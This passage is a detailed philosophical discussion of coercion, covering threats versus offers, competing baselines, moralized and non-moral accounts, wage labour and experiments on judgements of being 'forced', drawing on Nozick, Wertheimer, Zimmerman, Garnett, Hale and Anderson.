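| Subtraction, with the conditions about power | Threat | Threat | Threat only if she needs bread and the price is unfair |

The last row probably matches most people's judgements best, but the added conditions wrongly exclude some threats. Stevens accepts the condition about dependence and rejects the other two. Suppose P owes Q a million dollars and says he will repay it only if Q does him a favour. This is a threat even if Q is too rich to need the money, though it may be a weaker one than it would be against someone poor. Or suppose an employer tells an embezzler she will lose her job if she keeps stealing from the firm. The demand is fair, but it is clearly backed by a threat. Zimmerman gives a similar example from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years says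 he will stop unless it admits more women. He has no duty to give, and his demand may well be just, but the college would be right to feel threatened.

Another of Frankfurt's cases shows how much the unfair price matters. A judge tells a convicted thief that he will go to prison for ten years unless he pays a $50 fine. Frankfurt says that the judge is threatening prison but also offering a benefit, because the fine is lower than the judge could fairly demand. If a fair fine would have been $5,000, the thief is $4,950 better off than he had a right to expect. If the judge could not fairly fine him at all, he is $50 worse off. The fair price is a second baseline, and finding it requires a moral judgement. Frankfurt began with a subtraction that required none, but Zimmerman describes Frankfurt's finished account as even more thoroughly moral than Nozick's. Anderson's *Notes to Coercion* (2023),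 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that these conditions seem to be absent from the later and more influential part of Frankfurt's essay, which is about whether the victim can resist the desire that the threat arouses.

### How far back does the moral course go?

According to Kiener, Joel Feinberg criticised how Nozick understood the normal and moral courses, and Lyons criticised him for making the recipient's preference central to the choice between them.

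The moral course is hard to specify, and Zimmerman describes it in ways that set very different baselines. For the slave, he writes that the owner doesn't beat him, then adds that he would not be a slave at all. For the addict, he writes in one place that the dealer supplies no drug and in another that the man is not an addict. Suppose the moral course is a life without addiction, worth 150 to the addict. Refusing the dealer then leaves him 150 below it. This was meant to be a case where the two courses lead to different answers, but the dealer's proposal is now a threat by both. The stranger's proposal also becomes a threat, even though he had nothing to do with the addiction, because an addict without a dose is worse off than a man who never became one.

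The best reply is to ask only what this proposer ought to have done. The stranger has no duty to undo the addiction, so his proposal is again an offer. The slave owner ought to have freed the slave, so his proposal remains a threat.

Even with a moral baseline, we have to know what the proposer ought to do, and people disagree about that. Anderson gives the example of a man who comes across a drowning woman and could rescue her easily and without risk. On this baseline, demanding a huge payment for the rescue is a threat if leaving her to drown would violate her rights, and otherwise it isn't, however much he demands. Alan Wertheimer bases his own test on rights, but he allows that several baselines can be useful and that the choice depends on what the claim of coercion is for.

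Feinberg's own account avoids this by dropping baselines. As Kiener describes it, whether someone was coerced depends on how harmful he considers his alternatives and how much psychological pressure he feels. The slave faces a beating and the addict faces withdrawal, so both may well be coerced, and we don't have to decide what would normally happen to them. But this doesn't tell us whether either man received a threat or an offer. And when Feinberg writes that a coercive offer "rearranges" a person's options, he seems to rely on a baseline again, since we can't say P rearranged them without knowing what they were before.

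### Should the recipient's preference decide?

Suppose the addict is trying to quit and would prefer that the dealer sold him nothing. By Nozick's rule the baseline is now the moral course, in which he gets no dose. Refusing the proposal leaves him at that baseline, so the proposal is an offer, although the same words would be a threat to an addict who wants to keep buying. This may be right, since the man who wants to quit loses nothing he wants by refusing. But what an addict wants often changes. If he prefers to quit on Sunday evening and badly wants his dose on Monday morning, it seems odd that the same proposal should be an offer on Sunday and a threat on Monday.

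Zimmerman brings out a good rationale for Nozick's rule. Coercion is supposed to make people less free, yet a robber's victim who hands over her purse does what she most wants to do in the circumstances. The robber frustrates her desire to stay as she was before he spoke, when she didn't have to choose between her money and her life. If we leave her preferences out of the baseline, it is harder to explain why she is unfree when she gives in to the threat.

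Nozick also relies less on preferences than some later philosophers do. Anderson discusses Michael Gorr, who used the recipient's preferences to set the baseline itself. Gorr had to rule out preferences about what P fails to do, because otherwise every shopkeeper who doesn't give his goods away would be threatening his customers. Even so, he accepted the strange result that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, Smith's offer to stop for a fee is coercive. Nozick doesn't have to accept this, because he uses preferences only to choose between the normal and moral baselines when they differ. Here they don't differ, since Smith normally watches television and is morally free to do so.

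Lyons's own formula doesn't require such a choice. As Zimmerman states it, P's proposal to trade x for y is coercive if P knows that Q is rationally reluctant to give y for x, and Q knows either that he has a right to get x from P on easier terms or that P would have given it to him on easier terms if the chance to trade hadn't arisen. The slave has a right not to be beaten, and the addict knows that he would otherwise have got his dose for $20, so both proposals are coercive. Nozick's preference rule gives the same results because it, too, in effect counts a proposal as coercive if either kind of condition is met. The two differ over the addict who is trying to quit, whom Lyons can count as coerced provided that he is rationally reluctant to do the task.

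But Lyons's formula has its own weakness, because it requires Q to know about his right or about the easier terms. The widow in the earlier example doesn't know about her pension because the official has hidden it from her, so under this formula he doesn't coerce her when he offers her part of it for her vote. Nozick can reply that she would prefer the course in which the pension arrives if someone told her about it. That reply replaces her actual preference with the one she would have if she were better informed, and a defender of the preference rule might want to do the same for the addict.

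### Whose normal?

"Normal" can refer to what people in the proposer's position generally do, what this proposer usually does, or what the recipient expects. In Nozick's case of a drowning man, someone who demands money for a rescue is making a threat if people normally save drowning men, and an offer if they normally let them drown. Suppose nine boats in ten on a lake stop for a swimmer in trouble and charge nothing, but one skipper has sailed past every such swimmer he has seen. If he stops today and asks for $1,000, he is making a threat by the standard of what most boats do, but an offer by the standard of what he usually does.

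The skipper is making a threat if the baseline is what boats generally do, because the swimmer would normally be rescued for free. If the baseline is his own past behaviour, he is making an offer, and a more generous one than he has ever made before. If the baseline is what the swimmer expects, the answer depends on who she is. A tourist who has watched other boats make rescues all week expects him to pull her out for free, while a local who knows him expects to drown. If the baseline is what would have happened had this skipper stayed in harbour, the answer depends on whether another boat was near enough to reach her.

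If the baseline is how the proposer usually behaves, a consistently cruel person's threats can count as offers. Suppose a slave owner demands a task in return for not beating his slave that day. On this baseline, he is making a threat if he beats the slave one morning in ten, since he would probably have left him alone anyway. If he beats him every morning, the same demand is an offer. The proposer's habits also don't help when the two people have never met. Zimmerman notes that we can recognize a highwayman's threat without knowing how he has treated his victim in the past. In that case, Zimmerman thinks the relevant baseline is what the victim could have done for herself if the highwayman had made no proposal.

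What other people generally do is a better baseline for judging the highwayman's proposal, because most people on the road don't shoot travellers. But then we have to say which people, as with the typical chair of a charity. In a place where all slave owners beat their slaves, the slave owner's proposal is an offer if we compare him with other owners, but probably a threat if we compare him with everyone who lives there.

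Baldwin's baseline, what the recipient expects, seems to work well for proposals from strangers, since a traveller expects to reach the next town with her purse. But a proposer can change what she expects, as the employer did by starting the rumour about pay cuts. Stevens describes two highwaymen. One points a gun at a traveller and says "Your money or your life". The other first says "I am going to kill you", waits a while with the gun at the traveller's head, and then says "Your money or your life". By then the second traveller expects to die whatever she does. Compared with that, keeping her money leaves her no worse off and handing it over saves her life, so by Stevens's test the second highwayman is making an offer.

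Stevens saw no moral difference between the two robberies. The second highwayman could hardly defend himself in court by saying that he had raised the number of her options from one to two. Stevens concluded that some offers are coercive. Someone who would rather say that both highwaymen made threats can set the baseline before either of them spoke. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes the usual baseline as the situation "ex ante" (beforehand), and the two robberies differ only if that means the moment just before the demand for money.

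## Should the baseline be what would happen or what ought to happen?

In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer derived a two-condition test from how courts treat contracts, confessions and other things people agree to under pressure. A coerces B if A's proposal leaves B with alternatives so bad that accepting is the only reasonable choice, and if it makes B worse off than B has a right to be in relation to A. The second condition contains a moralized baseline.

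Suppose a swimmer is drowning and a man in a nearby boat says he will pull her out for $10,000. She will die if she refuses, so she has no reasonable choice. Whether he is coercing her then depends on whether he has a duty to rescue her for free. If he does, he is coercing her, and she doesn't have to pay him afterwards even though she agreed to. Otherwise, he is only driving a hard bargain.

In an intermediate case, he has to throw $2,000 worth of fish overboard to reach her in time. He may still have a duty to come, but she ought to pay for the fish. The baseline is then a rescue that costs her $2,000, so his price is $8,000 too high.

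The words "in relation to A" matter too. Suppose the town had promised lifeguards on this beach and then sent them home to save money. The swimmer had a right against the town to be rescued. If the man in the boat owes her nothing, perhaps because the water is dangerous for him as well, the town has wronged her but he hasn't coerced her.

*Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a teaching handout, sets out Wertheimer's three tests for finding a baseline. The statistical and moral tests resemble Nozick's normal and moral courses of events, except that the statistical test leaves out A's intervention. The phenomenological test uses how the proposal looks or feels to B. The swimmer will drown without the boat, so the man's proposal is an offer by the statistical test. It is also an offer by the phenomenological test if she can see that nobody else is near and so knows she would drown. By the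 moral test, it is a threat if the man has a duty to save her. The handout calls such a proposal an exploitative offer because it improves her prospects but leaves her worse off than she morally should be.

Different claims of coercion can also require different facts. According to the handout, the facts that make a confession invalid may not be enough to relieve someone of responsibility for a crime. For example, a detective who keeps a suspect awake for two nights may get a confession that no court should accept. But if a gang kept the suspect awake for two nights to make him kill someone, few people would excuse him entirely.

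### Two pharmacists

*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) adapts a pair of examples from Wertheimer that make the clearest case for a moral baseline. B urgently needs a medicine. In one example, a private pharmacist prepares it and charges $50, a reasonable price given her costs and one B can easily afford. In the other, the state pays the pharmacist to dispense the medicine for free, but she demands $50 for herself. Both pharmacists refuse to hand over the medicine unless B pays, and he has little choice but to do so. Yet only the corrupt pharmacist seems to owe B his $50 back. The obvious difference is that B had a right to free medicine from her but not from the private pharmacist.

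Someone who prefers a predicted baseline could explain this case without mentioning rights, since state pharmacists normally hand over the medicine for nothing and B is therefore worse off than he would normally have been. But habitual wrongdoing raises the same problem here as it did with the slave owner. If this pharmacist has taken $50 from every customer for twenty years, her usual conduct would have left B no better off, yet he still seems entitled to his money back. Garnett accepts that some factual difference, such as a statute about free medicine, will always accompany the moral one, but he argues that the factual difference matters because of the moral one.

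The baseline must include only the rights that B has all things considered. Garnett imagines a man who won't let you climb into his walled garden unless you sign a contract. He restricts your freedom of movement, and people generally have some claim to move about freely, but you have no right to be in his garden. If you sign to get in, you can't escape the contract by saying he coerced you.

This baseline also gives results that many people reject. Garnett describes a woman who tells a man hopelessly in love with her that she will leave him unless he breaks with his religious community, a buyer who offers a man in extreme poverty $1,000 for a kidney, far less than its market price, and a government that threatens a habitual drunk driver with a fair penalty to stop him. The man in love has no right to the relationship, the poor man has no right to the buyer's money, and the driver has no right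 to escape a fair penalty. So if we measure from their rights, nobody has coerced any of them. Wertheimer answered that hard choices that don't arise from injustice are "not coercive in any important moral sense".

### The charge of circularity

Suppose a student argues that conscription is wrong because it is coercive. If "coercive" means "violates people's rights", she has said only that conscription is wrong because it violates them. She still has to say which right it violates and why people have that right. Once she has, she no longer needs to mention coercion. Garnett concedes that, on the moralized account, coercion can't be one of the basic ideas from which a moral theory starts.

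The dispute matters most for wage labour. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered a worker who must take an unpleasant job or starve. Other people's actions have limited the worker's options, but Nozick held that this makes his choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. He compared the worker to someone looking for a spouse. Suppose 26 women and 26 men all want to marry, and the members of each sex agree on how to rank the other. The two ranked highest marry first, then the next two, and so on. The last two would each have preferred somebody else, but nobody who married earlier wronged them. Nozick concluded that they choose voluntarily if they marry each other rather than stay single, and that the worker also chooses voluntarily if the employers and owners have acted within their rights.

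The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that, if Nozick were right, a justly imprisoned murderer would not be forced to stay in prison. He also compared two farmers who fence off land that villagers walk across. The villagers have a right of way across the first farm, while the second farmer has merely tolerated them crossing his. Only the first farmer acts wrongly, but both leave the villagers no option except to go round. Cohen thought the villagers were plainly forced to take another route in both cases.

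Cohen is right about the ordinary meaning of "forced". A defender of Nozick can accept this and say that the farmer who withdrew his permission forced the villagers to go round but didn't wrong them. The defender can also say that workers are forced into wage labour but that nobody has wronged them. This is a different argument from denying that they are forced, and it requires showing that the owners are entitled to what they own.

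The argument is circular if the defender then says that the owners are entitled to their property because they got it through voluntary exchange, since he has just used their entitlement to show that exchange is voluntary. Nozick tried to avoid this with a separate account of how people first come to own things. It included John Locke's condition that whoever takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a kind of baseline. Nozick's version compares people with how they would fare if the thing had stayed unowned. Suppose a worker could gather 20 units of food on unowned land. If the only job available now pays 30 units, the owners have left him no worse off. If it pays 15, they have left him worse off, and Nozick could no longer call the job voluntary simply because the owners hold title to the land. Property rights in Nozick's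 account therefore depend on a prediction of what would happen if the land had no owners.

People who defend markets by their results have less need to settle this question. Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007) describes the view that there are no natural rights and that the only question is whether government does more harm than good. On this view, calling a minimum wage coercive doesn't show that it is a bad policy.

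Alexander concluded instead that the argument about whether wage offers leave workers unfree should give way to one about whether property is justly distributed. Zimmerman replied in *More on Coercive Wage Offers* by defending an account of coercion without moral premises. Serena Olsaretti went further and argued that libertarians misunderstand voluntary action and should reject the free market by their own principles. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein 2022) examines that claim. Garnett thinks Olsaretti's argument partly fails to address the libertarian position. Olsaretti shows that many workers don't choose their jobs voluntarily, but libertarians most need to defend the claim that nobody has wronged those workers, and someone can choose involuntarily without being wronged.

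The charge of circularity succeeds only against someone who uses a claim about coercion to justify the same rights that set the moral baseline. B's right to free medicine comes from a statute, which a judge can look up without knowing what coercion is. She can then use that right to decide whether the pharmacist coerced B.

### Does every owner coerce?

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that there is a great deal of coercion in what people call a free market. Owning something means the law stops other people from using it without your consent. A person who owns nothing can't legally take the food he needs, so he has to buy it, and to get the money he has to work on terms an employer will accept. The employer doesn't need to threaten him, because the law will use force against him if he takes food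 without paying. Hale added that workers coerce employers too, by withholding labour that employers need, and that incomes depend largely on who can put more pressure on whom.

On this view, whether an owner's proposal is a threat depends on how much legal protection we imagine removing. Suppose a loaf is worth 5 to a hungry man and the baker charges 3. If the law stopped protecting only that loaf, the man could take it and gain 5. Compared with that, he loses 3 by buying it and 5 by going without, so the baker is making a threat. But if the law stopped protecting all bread, bakers would have little reason to bake, and the man might well have no bread. Compared with having none, he gains 2 by buying the loaf and loses nothing by refusing, so the baker is making an offer.

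In *Are Markets Coercive?*, a post about his 2026 article of the same name in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, Matt Zwolinski objects that Hale's reasoning applies to kidneys as well as bread. A dying patient needs a kidney, and a healthy stranger refuses to give up one of hers. The law protects her refusal by force, just as it protects the baker's, so by Hale's reasoning she coerces the patient, which seems absurd. Zwolinski's article calls Hale's position "baseline nihilism". He argues that if every legal right is coercive, we can't use the word to pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism. He thinks libertarians make the opposite mistake when they define voluntary exchange as free of coercion, because they then can't use coercion to explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly.

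The kidney example refutes Hale only if calling something coercive condemns it, and Hale didn't use the word that way. He could reply that the law does restrict the patient, by stopping him from taking a kidney by force, and that the law is right to do so. Zwolinski can hardly call this reply absurd, because he agrees that state-backed restrictions are coercion "in a perfectly real descriptive sense". The example works much better against modern writers who quote Hale to show that capitalism is bad because it rests on coercion, since they would have to object to the right to keep both one's kidneys for the same reason.

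Hale's example of the loaf does suggest a baseline for any right we choose, which is what others could do if the law stopped enforcing that right and nothing else changed. But we can construct the same kind of baseline for the rights of the people complaining. The hungry man loses from the baker's right to his bread but gains from his own right not to have his coat stolen. To compare two systems of property, we need to know how much each one restricts people and what they get in return. Zwolinski is right that we can't learn this merely by pointing out the coercion in one of them.

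His own proposal is to identify coercion without a moral test and then judge how much it matters. It matters less where people have good alternatives, their vital interests are safe and power is widely spread. Coercion by a mining company that is the only employer for a hundred miles would be serious on all three counts if its workers had no savings or welfare benefits. It would matter less if ten employers competed for workers in a country with a decent safety net. Moral judgement still enters, for instance in deciding which interests are vital, but people who disagree about property rights can still agree on how many employers there are.

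Zwolinski's definition of coercion seems too narrow in one respect. A commenter on his post pointed out that the paper limits coercion to restrictions that people impose with power backed by institutions. An ordinary bandit coerces his victims even though institutions are against him.

### What is the claim of coercion for?

Much of this disagreement is about what people want to establish when they say that A coerced B. Garnett lists three common conclusions: that A acted wrongly, that B isn't fully responsible for what he did, and that B shouldn't be held to what he agreed. The legal theorist Mitchell Berman, in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* (2002), held that coercion claims matter morally only when they support conclusions such as these, and that different conclusions depend on different facts.

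Suppose a man threatens to break a farmer's window, which would cost £80 to replace, unless the farmer burns down a neighbour's barn. The man acts wrongly in making the threat, because he has no right to break the window. But the farmer is still to blame if he burns the barn, because saving an £80 window is a poor excuse for arson. He would have a much better excuse if the man had threatened to kill his daughter. We can decide whether the man acted wrongly and whether the farmer is to blame without settling whether the threat to the window coerced the farmer. Both decisions require moral judgement. The first depends on what the man had a right to threaten, and the second on whether the farmer could justify giving in.

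Garnett thinks Berman leaves out one more use. People also say "A coerced B" to point out something bad in B's life, whether or not A wronged him. When Marx said workers' labour was coerced, he was describing how they spent their days serving somebody else's purposes. He had little interest in whether their contracts were valid. Jeremy Bentham thought all law was coercive, including good law, because it pains the people it deters from doing what they want.

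For this use, Garnett proposes a separate concept without a moralized baseline. A subjects B to his will if three things are true:

- B acts because he believes it is his only way to avoid something unbearably bad;
- A has got B to act by helping to make that belief true, or by deceiving him into it;
- A isn't moved only by reasons that also move B.

The condition about reasons excludes simple kindness. If you are in terrible pain and I give you a painkiller so that you will take it and feel better, we both want your pain to stop. If I also want to test a new drug on you, and you don't share that aim, you are subject to my will as far as the test is concerned.

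The buyer of the kidney meets all three conditions. The poor man sells because he would otherwise starve, the buyer's offer has made selling his only way to avoid starving, and the buyer wants a kidney while the seller wants to eat. Garnett says this would be just as true if the price were a million dollars. The buyer would no longer be exploiting the seller, but the seller would still have no choice but to do what the buyer wanted.

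Garnett holds that a person can be coerced without losing any options. He imagines a highwayman who, unknown to anyone, would have collapsed from a heart attack if his victim had refused to pay. She hands over her money in fear. She could have kept both her money and her life, so by the baseline of what would really have happened, the robber took away none of her options. He still coerced her, so her belief about what would happen if she refused matters more here than what would have happened.

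The two concepts give different answers in several cases:

| Case | Does A threaten B's rights? | Does A subject B to A's will? |
|---|---|---|
| State pharmacist demands $50 for free medicine | Yes | Yes |
| Private pharmacist charges $50 | No | Yes, if B has no other source |
| Buyer offers a starving man $1,000 for a kidney | No | Yes |
| State threatens a fair penalty for drunk driving | No | Yes |
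| Customs official demands $100 or he will seize a rich man's $110 tie | Yes | No |

The customs official is another of Garnett's examples. The traveller owns many ties, has no special feeling for this one and could easily defy the official, but he pays because it saves him $10. Garnett counts this as coercion in the sense that involves wrongdoing, since the official threatens to violate the traveller's property rights. It is less clear that Wertheimer could agree, because the traveller seems to have a reasonable choice. To agree, Wertheimer would have to say that giving up your own tie is never a reasonable alternative when the person demanding it has no right to it, which would make the condition about choice depend on a moral judgement too.

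The entry for the private pharmacist is harder to accept. Garnett presents her as doing nothing wrong, and she charges a fair price. But by his three conditions, she subjects B to her will if she owns the only pharmacy in town and wants the money. If another pharmacy opens across the road, she stops doing so, though she hasn't changed her price or her behaviour. Garnett accepts a similar result for employers, where a worker with two acceptable job offers is subject to neither employer. He therefore thinks the important question is how often workers get more than one acceptable offer.

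Garnett concludes that both sides of the dispute over wage labour are probably right. An employer who offers a starving man a dangerous job at low pay may violate no right of his, perhaps because she would go bankrupt if she paid more, or because she owes her help to somebody even poorer. But he is still subject to her will, which is bad for him even if taking the job is his best option. This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to keep capitalism. As Garnett says, we would have to compare all its harms and benefits with those of some other system.

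### Looking at the coercer's power

In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson argues that most of these theories concentrate on how B's situation has changed and neglect what enables A to change it. Nozick's conditions on the coercer concern what he communicates, intends and believes, so a child with a toy water pistol could satisfy them as well as a man with a gun. The account excludes the child only because nobody takes him seriously, and it doesn't explain why people take the man with the gun seriously.

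Carrying out a threat is often irrational. Suppose a robber wants a purse worth $100, and shooting its owner would bring him a risk of prison that he would pay $5,000 to avoid. If she refuses, he does better by walking away. If she knows this, she should refuse, so he has no reason to threaten her. People still hand over their purses, and Anderson's explanation is that the robber can destroy her with little harm or risk to himself compared with hers, so she would be unwise to gamble on his being perfectly rational. His power also explains why he can usually bluff more safely than she can, since she may die if she pretends not to care and he doesn't believe her.

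In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) traces most recent theories of coercion to Nozick's 1969 essay. Before that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most writers had connected coercion with force, violence and threats of them. Anderson returns to this older idea. On his account, A coerces B by using a power, such as the ability to injure or imprison B, to make it necessary for B to do as A demands. People need to avoid injury and prison to pursue almost any goal, so a threat of either can get them to do many different things.

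If a policeman points a gun at a mugger and tells him to let his victim go, then by a moral baseline he doesn't coerce the mugger, who has no right to continue. Anderson thinks we need a word for what the policeman and the mugger are both doing. If a charity starts collecting a tax for the poor at gunpoint, the government may stop it, even if the charity's purpose is as good as the government's. The natural explanation is that private groups aren't allowed to use coercion. That explanation requires us to recognize coercion before deciding whether it is wrong.

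A defender of rights can answer that people have a right not to be taxed by charities but no such right against a legitimate government. But it is hard to explain why governments should have this special permission without mentioning how dangerous coercion is in private hands. This supports Anderson's claim that his approach helps to explain why a state's authority depends on a monopoly over the right to coerce.

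His account also covers people who would have complied anyway. In the earlier example of theft, the threat of prison changed the behaviour of only one person in 100, so its power by Dahl's measure was 0.01. On Anderson's account, the law coerces all 100, because it constrains what they may do whether or not they want to steal. This fits the common view that criminal law is coercive, but Dahl's number is much more useful to a legislator who wants to know what would happen if she repealed the law.

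Anderson avoids baselines most successfully with threats of violence, since no theory is needed to see that being shot is worse than not being shot. But he also wants to cover economic power, where a baseline is harder to avoid. An employer who can dismiss a family's only breadwinner may have coercive power over that worker, while a bookseller who won't sell a rare book doesn't seem to have such power over his customer, even though both would be withholding something that belongs to them. To say that the employer can harm the worker but the bookseller can only decline to benefit the customer, we have to know what the worker and the customer would otherwise have had.

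### Experiments on who was forced

Several experiments have tested whether moral judgement affects what people mean by "forced". In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, Jonathan Phillips and Joshua Knobe (2009) gave people two versions of an example from Aristotle. A captain is caught in a storm, and his ship will sink unless he makes it lighter. He throws his cargo overboard in one version and his wife in the other. The danger is the same in both, but people agreed more strongly that he was forced to act when he threw out the cargo.

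In another of their stories, the chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. In one version the drug will cure the patient, but the doctor dislikes her and doesn't want her to recover. In the other it will kill the patient, whom the doctor likes and wants to recover. The order goes against the doctor's wishes both times, but people were more inclined to say that the doctor had to obey it when the drug would cure the patient.

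Liane Young and Phillips (2011), in *The Paradox of Moral Focus*, asked about both people in such a relationship. When X made Y do something immoral, participants tended to agree that X forced Y but not that Y was forced by X, though the two statements describe the same event. The difference appeared only when X was a person acting intentionally. Shifting participants' attention from one person to the other also changed their answers. Young and Phillips suggested that people may want to blame whichever person they are thinking about, and so attribute more force to X when thinking about X and more freedom to Y when thinking about Y.

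Phillips, Jamie Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying Morality's Influence on Non-Moral Judgments*, found the effect again with the earlier materials. They proposed that when someone does something immoral, people think more readily of what he could have done instead, so he seems less forced. They tested this by making alternatives more or less relevant without changing the morality of the act. This also changed how forced the person seemed. If they are right, moral judgement affects which alternatives people compare the act with, before they consciously choose any baseline.

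These results support Wertheimer less than they may seem to. The experiments varied whether the act someone was pressured into was wrong, such as drowning a wife or killing a patient. Wertheimer's condition about rights concerns whether the person applying the pressure threatens to do something wrong, as the corrupt pharmacist does. An experiment on the two pharmacists would test his view more directly. The results are more relevant to Berman's separate question of whether someone who gives in is to blame, and participants may have been answering that question when asked about force.

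The stories also differ in more than morality. Losing a wife is far worse than losing cargo, so risking sinking to keep her on board seems more reasonable than doing the same for cargo. People might call the captain in the wife story less forced for that reason alone. Even if most people do use "forced" as a partly moral word, a philosopher can still say they are mistaken. The finding that they accept "X forced Y" while rejecting "Y was forced by X" suggests that some of them are mistaken.

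## What if the person making the proposal created the alternative?

Some offers are attractive only because the person making them has taken away every better option. If a man throws a swimmer off a pier and then says he will pull her out in return for her life savings, she gains by accepting, since she would otherwise drown. Zimmerman agrees that this is an offer, but calls it coercive because the man put her in the water.

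Zimmerman wanted to explain such cases without mentioning anyone's rights, partly to avoid the charge of circularity. He also thought Nozick's two baselines led to two unrelated explanations of why coercion is wrong. The slave owner acts wrongly because he breaks a duty not to beat the slave. The dealer has no duty to sell drugs, so if his threat is wrong, it must be for some other reason. Zimmerman preferred to explain both cases in the same way, by saying that the coercer frustrates the victim's strong desire to be in a different situation, or uses the victim's desires as a mere tool.

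### Being kept from something better

Zimmerman keeps a morally neutral baseline, usually the normal course of events, to distinguish offers from threats, so he accepts that the slave owner is making an offer. He then adds a second comparison, with another situation Q could have been in before P said anything. P's offer is coercive if that situation is feasible, Q would strongly prefer it, and P prevents her from being in it. The slave could be free, he would much rather be free, and the owner stops him.

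The condition about prevention matters most in a case with two factory owners on an island. The first owner kidnaps a worker from the mainland and leaves her on the beach. The next day he offers to keep her from starving if she takes a job in his factory, where the work is much worse than at home. Suppose instead that the owner of the island's only other factory, where the jobs are just as bad, finds her first and makes the same proposal. He had no part in the kidnapping. If starving is worth 0 to her, a job in either factory 20 and a job at home 100, either proposal would leave her 20 better off than starving and 80 worse off than at home. For Zimmerman, only the kidnapper coerces her, because only he is keeping her from the job at home. The other owner merely exploits her.

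The woman would be just as stranded if a storm had washed her ashore, and her promise to work for very low pay might be just as void whichever owner extracted it. Zimmerman grants both points, but the first is about whether she is free, and the second is about whether she must keep her promise. He is asking whether one particular person coerced her.

The person making a proposal can prevent the other person from having something better without having taken it from her. For example, a slave owner who bought his slave from someone else still stops him from leaving. Now suppose a man knows that a woman can't swim and removes the life jacket from her boat before she goes out. If the boat capsizes by accident and he demands her savings for a rescue, he is coercing her. Zimmerman is also inclined to say that someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick man an outrageous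 price coerces him. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin, the same price would only be exploitative.

It also matters how much P would lose by bringing about the better situation. Taking the worker home might cost a year's profits. The second factory owner can say that this makes her return unfeasible, since he is only failing to help. The kidnapper can't say this, just as a slave owner can't justify keeping his slaves by saying that freeing them would ruin him.

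### Wages

By this test, capitalists' wage offers are coercive if and only if workers would strongly prefer some feasible alternative and capitalists prevent them from having it. Zimmerman didn't claim that real wage offers meet these conditions, but he described what would have to be true for them to do so. Early factory workers may have been better off in their villages before landowners enclosed the common land. If they could still have gone back to village life, and the capitalist class stopped them, their wage offers were coercive. Some decades later, before industrial socialism was possible, factories may have made some workers richer than they would have been in a village. If so, those workers were not coerced, compared with the alternatives outside capitalism.

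When many employers compete, it is hard to say that any one of them prevents a better alternative. Suppose a hundred employers each pay 30 and together prevent a cooperative that could pay 50 from starting. If one employer withdrew his offer, the worker would earn 30 from another. If nobody offered wages, she would earn 50 at the cooperative. Zimmerman concludes that a wage offer in a competitive market can be coercive only by the second comparison, which removes all wage offers instead of just one. This is the case of Aldo and Carlo on a larger scale, since another employer would replace any one who withdrew.

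Capitalists might together prevent the alternative, for example by breaking unions. Zimmerman looks for people who prevent it, but Ann Cudd argues that the structure of an economy can keep workers from something better without anyone intending it.

### Can "prevent" do without rights?

Alexander objected to Zimmerman that capitalists could give all their capital to the workers. The workers would presumably like that, and the capitalists prevent it by refusing. Nearly every wage offer would then be coercive under Zimmerman's test, and the test would no longer separate the bad offers from the rest.

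The natural reply is that refusing to give someone something is different from preventing her from having it. Zimmerman relies on this distinction in discussing a group in Youngstown, Ohio, that tried to buy a steel plant its owner was closing but couldn't raise the money. He leaves open whether those who controlled the capital prevented the purchase or only declined to help. If they prevented it, the wage offers that workers then faced meet one condition for coercion. If they only declined to help, the offers are at most exploitative.

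But the distinction between preventing people from working and declining to help them may itself depend on who owns what. If workers walked into an idle factory and started the machines, the owner would have to call the police to get them out, which looks like preventing them from working. Anyone who says the owner is only declining to help them seems to assume that he rightfully owns the factory.

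An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's paper raised the same problem with two cases about a car. In the first, Q can't earn a living without a car. She scrimps to buy one, and years later P steals it and offers to return it if she does something unpleasant for him. In the second, Q stole the car from P, who owns many. Years later he finds it, takes it back and makes her the same offer. In both cases P takes a car that Q depends on, and the main difference is whether he has a right to it. Zimmerman says the first offer is clearly coercive, but he isn't sure about the second. He adds that if his theory best explains why coercion is wrong, we may have to give up some intuitions that conflict with it.

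Zimmerman could also define prevention by a counterfactual that leaves out ownership: P prevents Q from having something if she would have it without P. A man who fences off a natural spring prevents his neighbours from drinking, because the spring would be there without him. A woman who builds a mill and charges people to use it doesn't prevent anyone from grinding corn, because without her there would be no mill. This answers Alexander so far as capitalists have created their own capital. But if the woman leaves the mill to her son, it would be there without him, so he prevents people from using it even if he charges exactly what she did. The second car case also depends on how much of P's history we remove. If he hadn't taken the car back, Q would still have it, but if he had never existed, she would have had no car to steal. Zimmerman can therefore do without rights, but he has to decide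 how much of the proposer's history to remove, and he may have to accept that an heir can coerce people by making the same proposal that the founder made without coercing anyone.

In *Toward A Theory of Coercion* (1986), Gorr agrees with Zimmerman that coercion isn't a moral concept, but denies that offers can coerce. A hard case for him is a provider who takes $5,000 for a service and then refuses to perform it without another $5,000, since the provider seems only to be withholding a benefit. Gorr answers that the provider is threatening the customer, because by making the agreement he set off a chain of events that will leave her with neither her money nor the service unless he intervenes. Zimmerman discusses a similar case, in which P won't repay an old debt unless Q does him a favour, and counts it as a coercive offer. Both philosophers consider what the proposer did earlier, and differ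 mainly over whether to call such a proposal a threat or a coercive offer.

### What would he have done if he couldn't threaten?

A pair of Zimmerman's cases suggests that the proposer's intentions can matter too. A prosecutor with a strong case charges Q with trafficking in heroin. He then realizes he could get evidence against her accomplices by letting her plead guilty to possession. A second prosecutor has a weak case but brings the same charge to frighten Q into accepting a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second is coercing her. The first would have brought the charge anyway, while the second brought it only to bargain with it.

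Elhauge's test for contrived threats is based on the same difference. The test depends on what the threatener would have done if he had been unable to make the threat. If he would have taken the threatened action anyway, he is giving an uncontrived warning.

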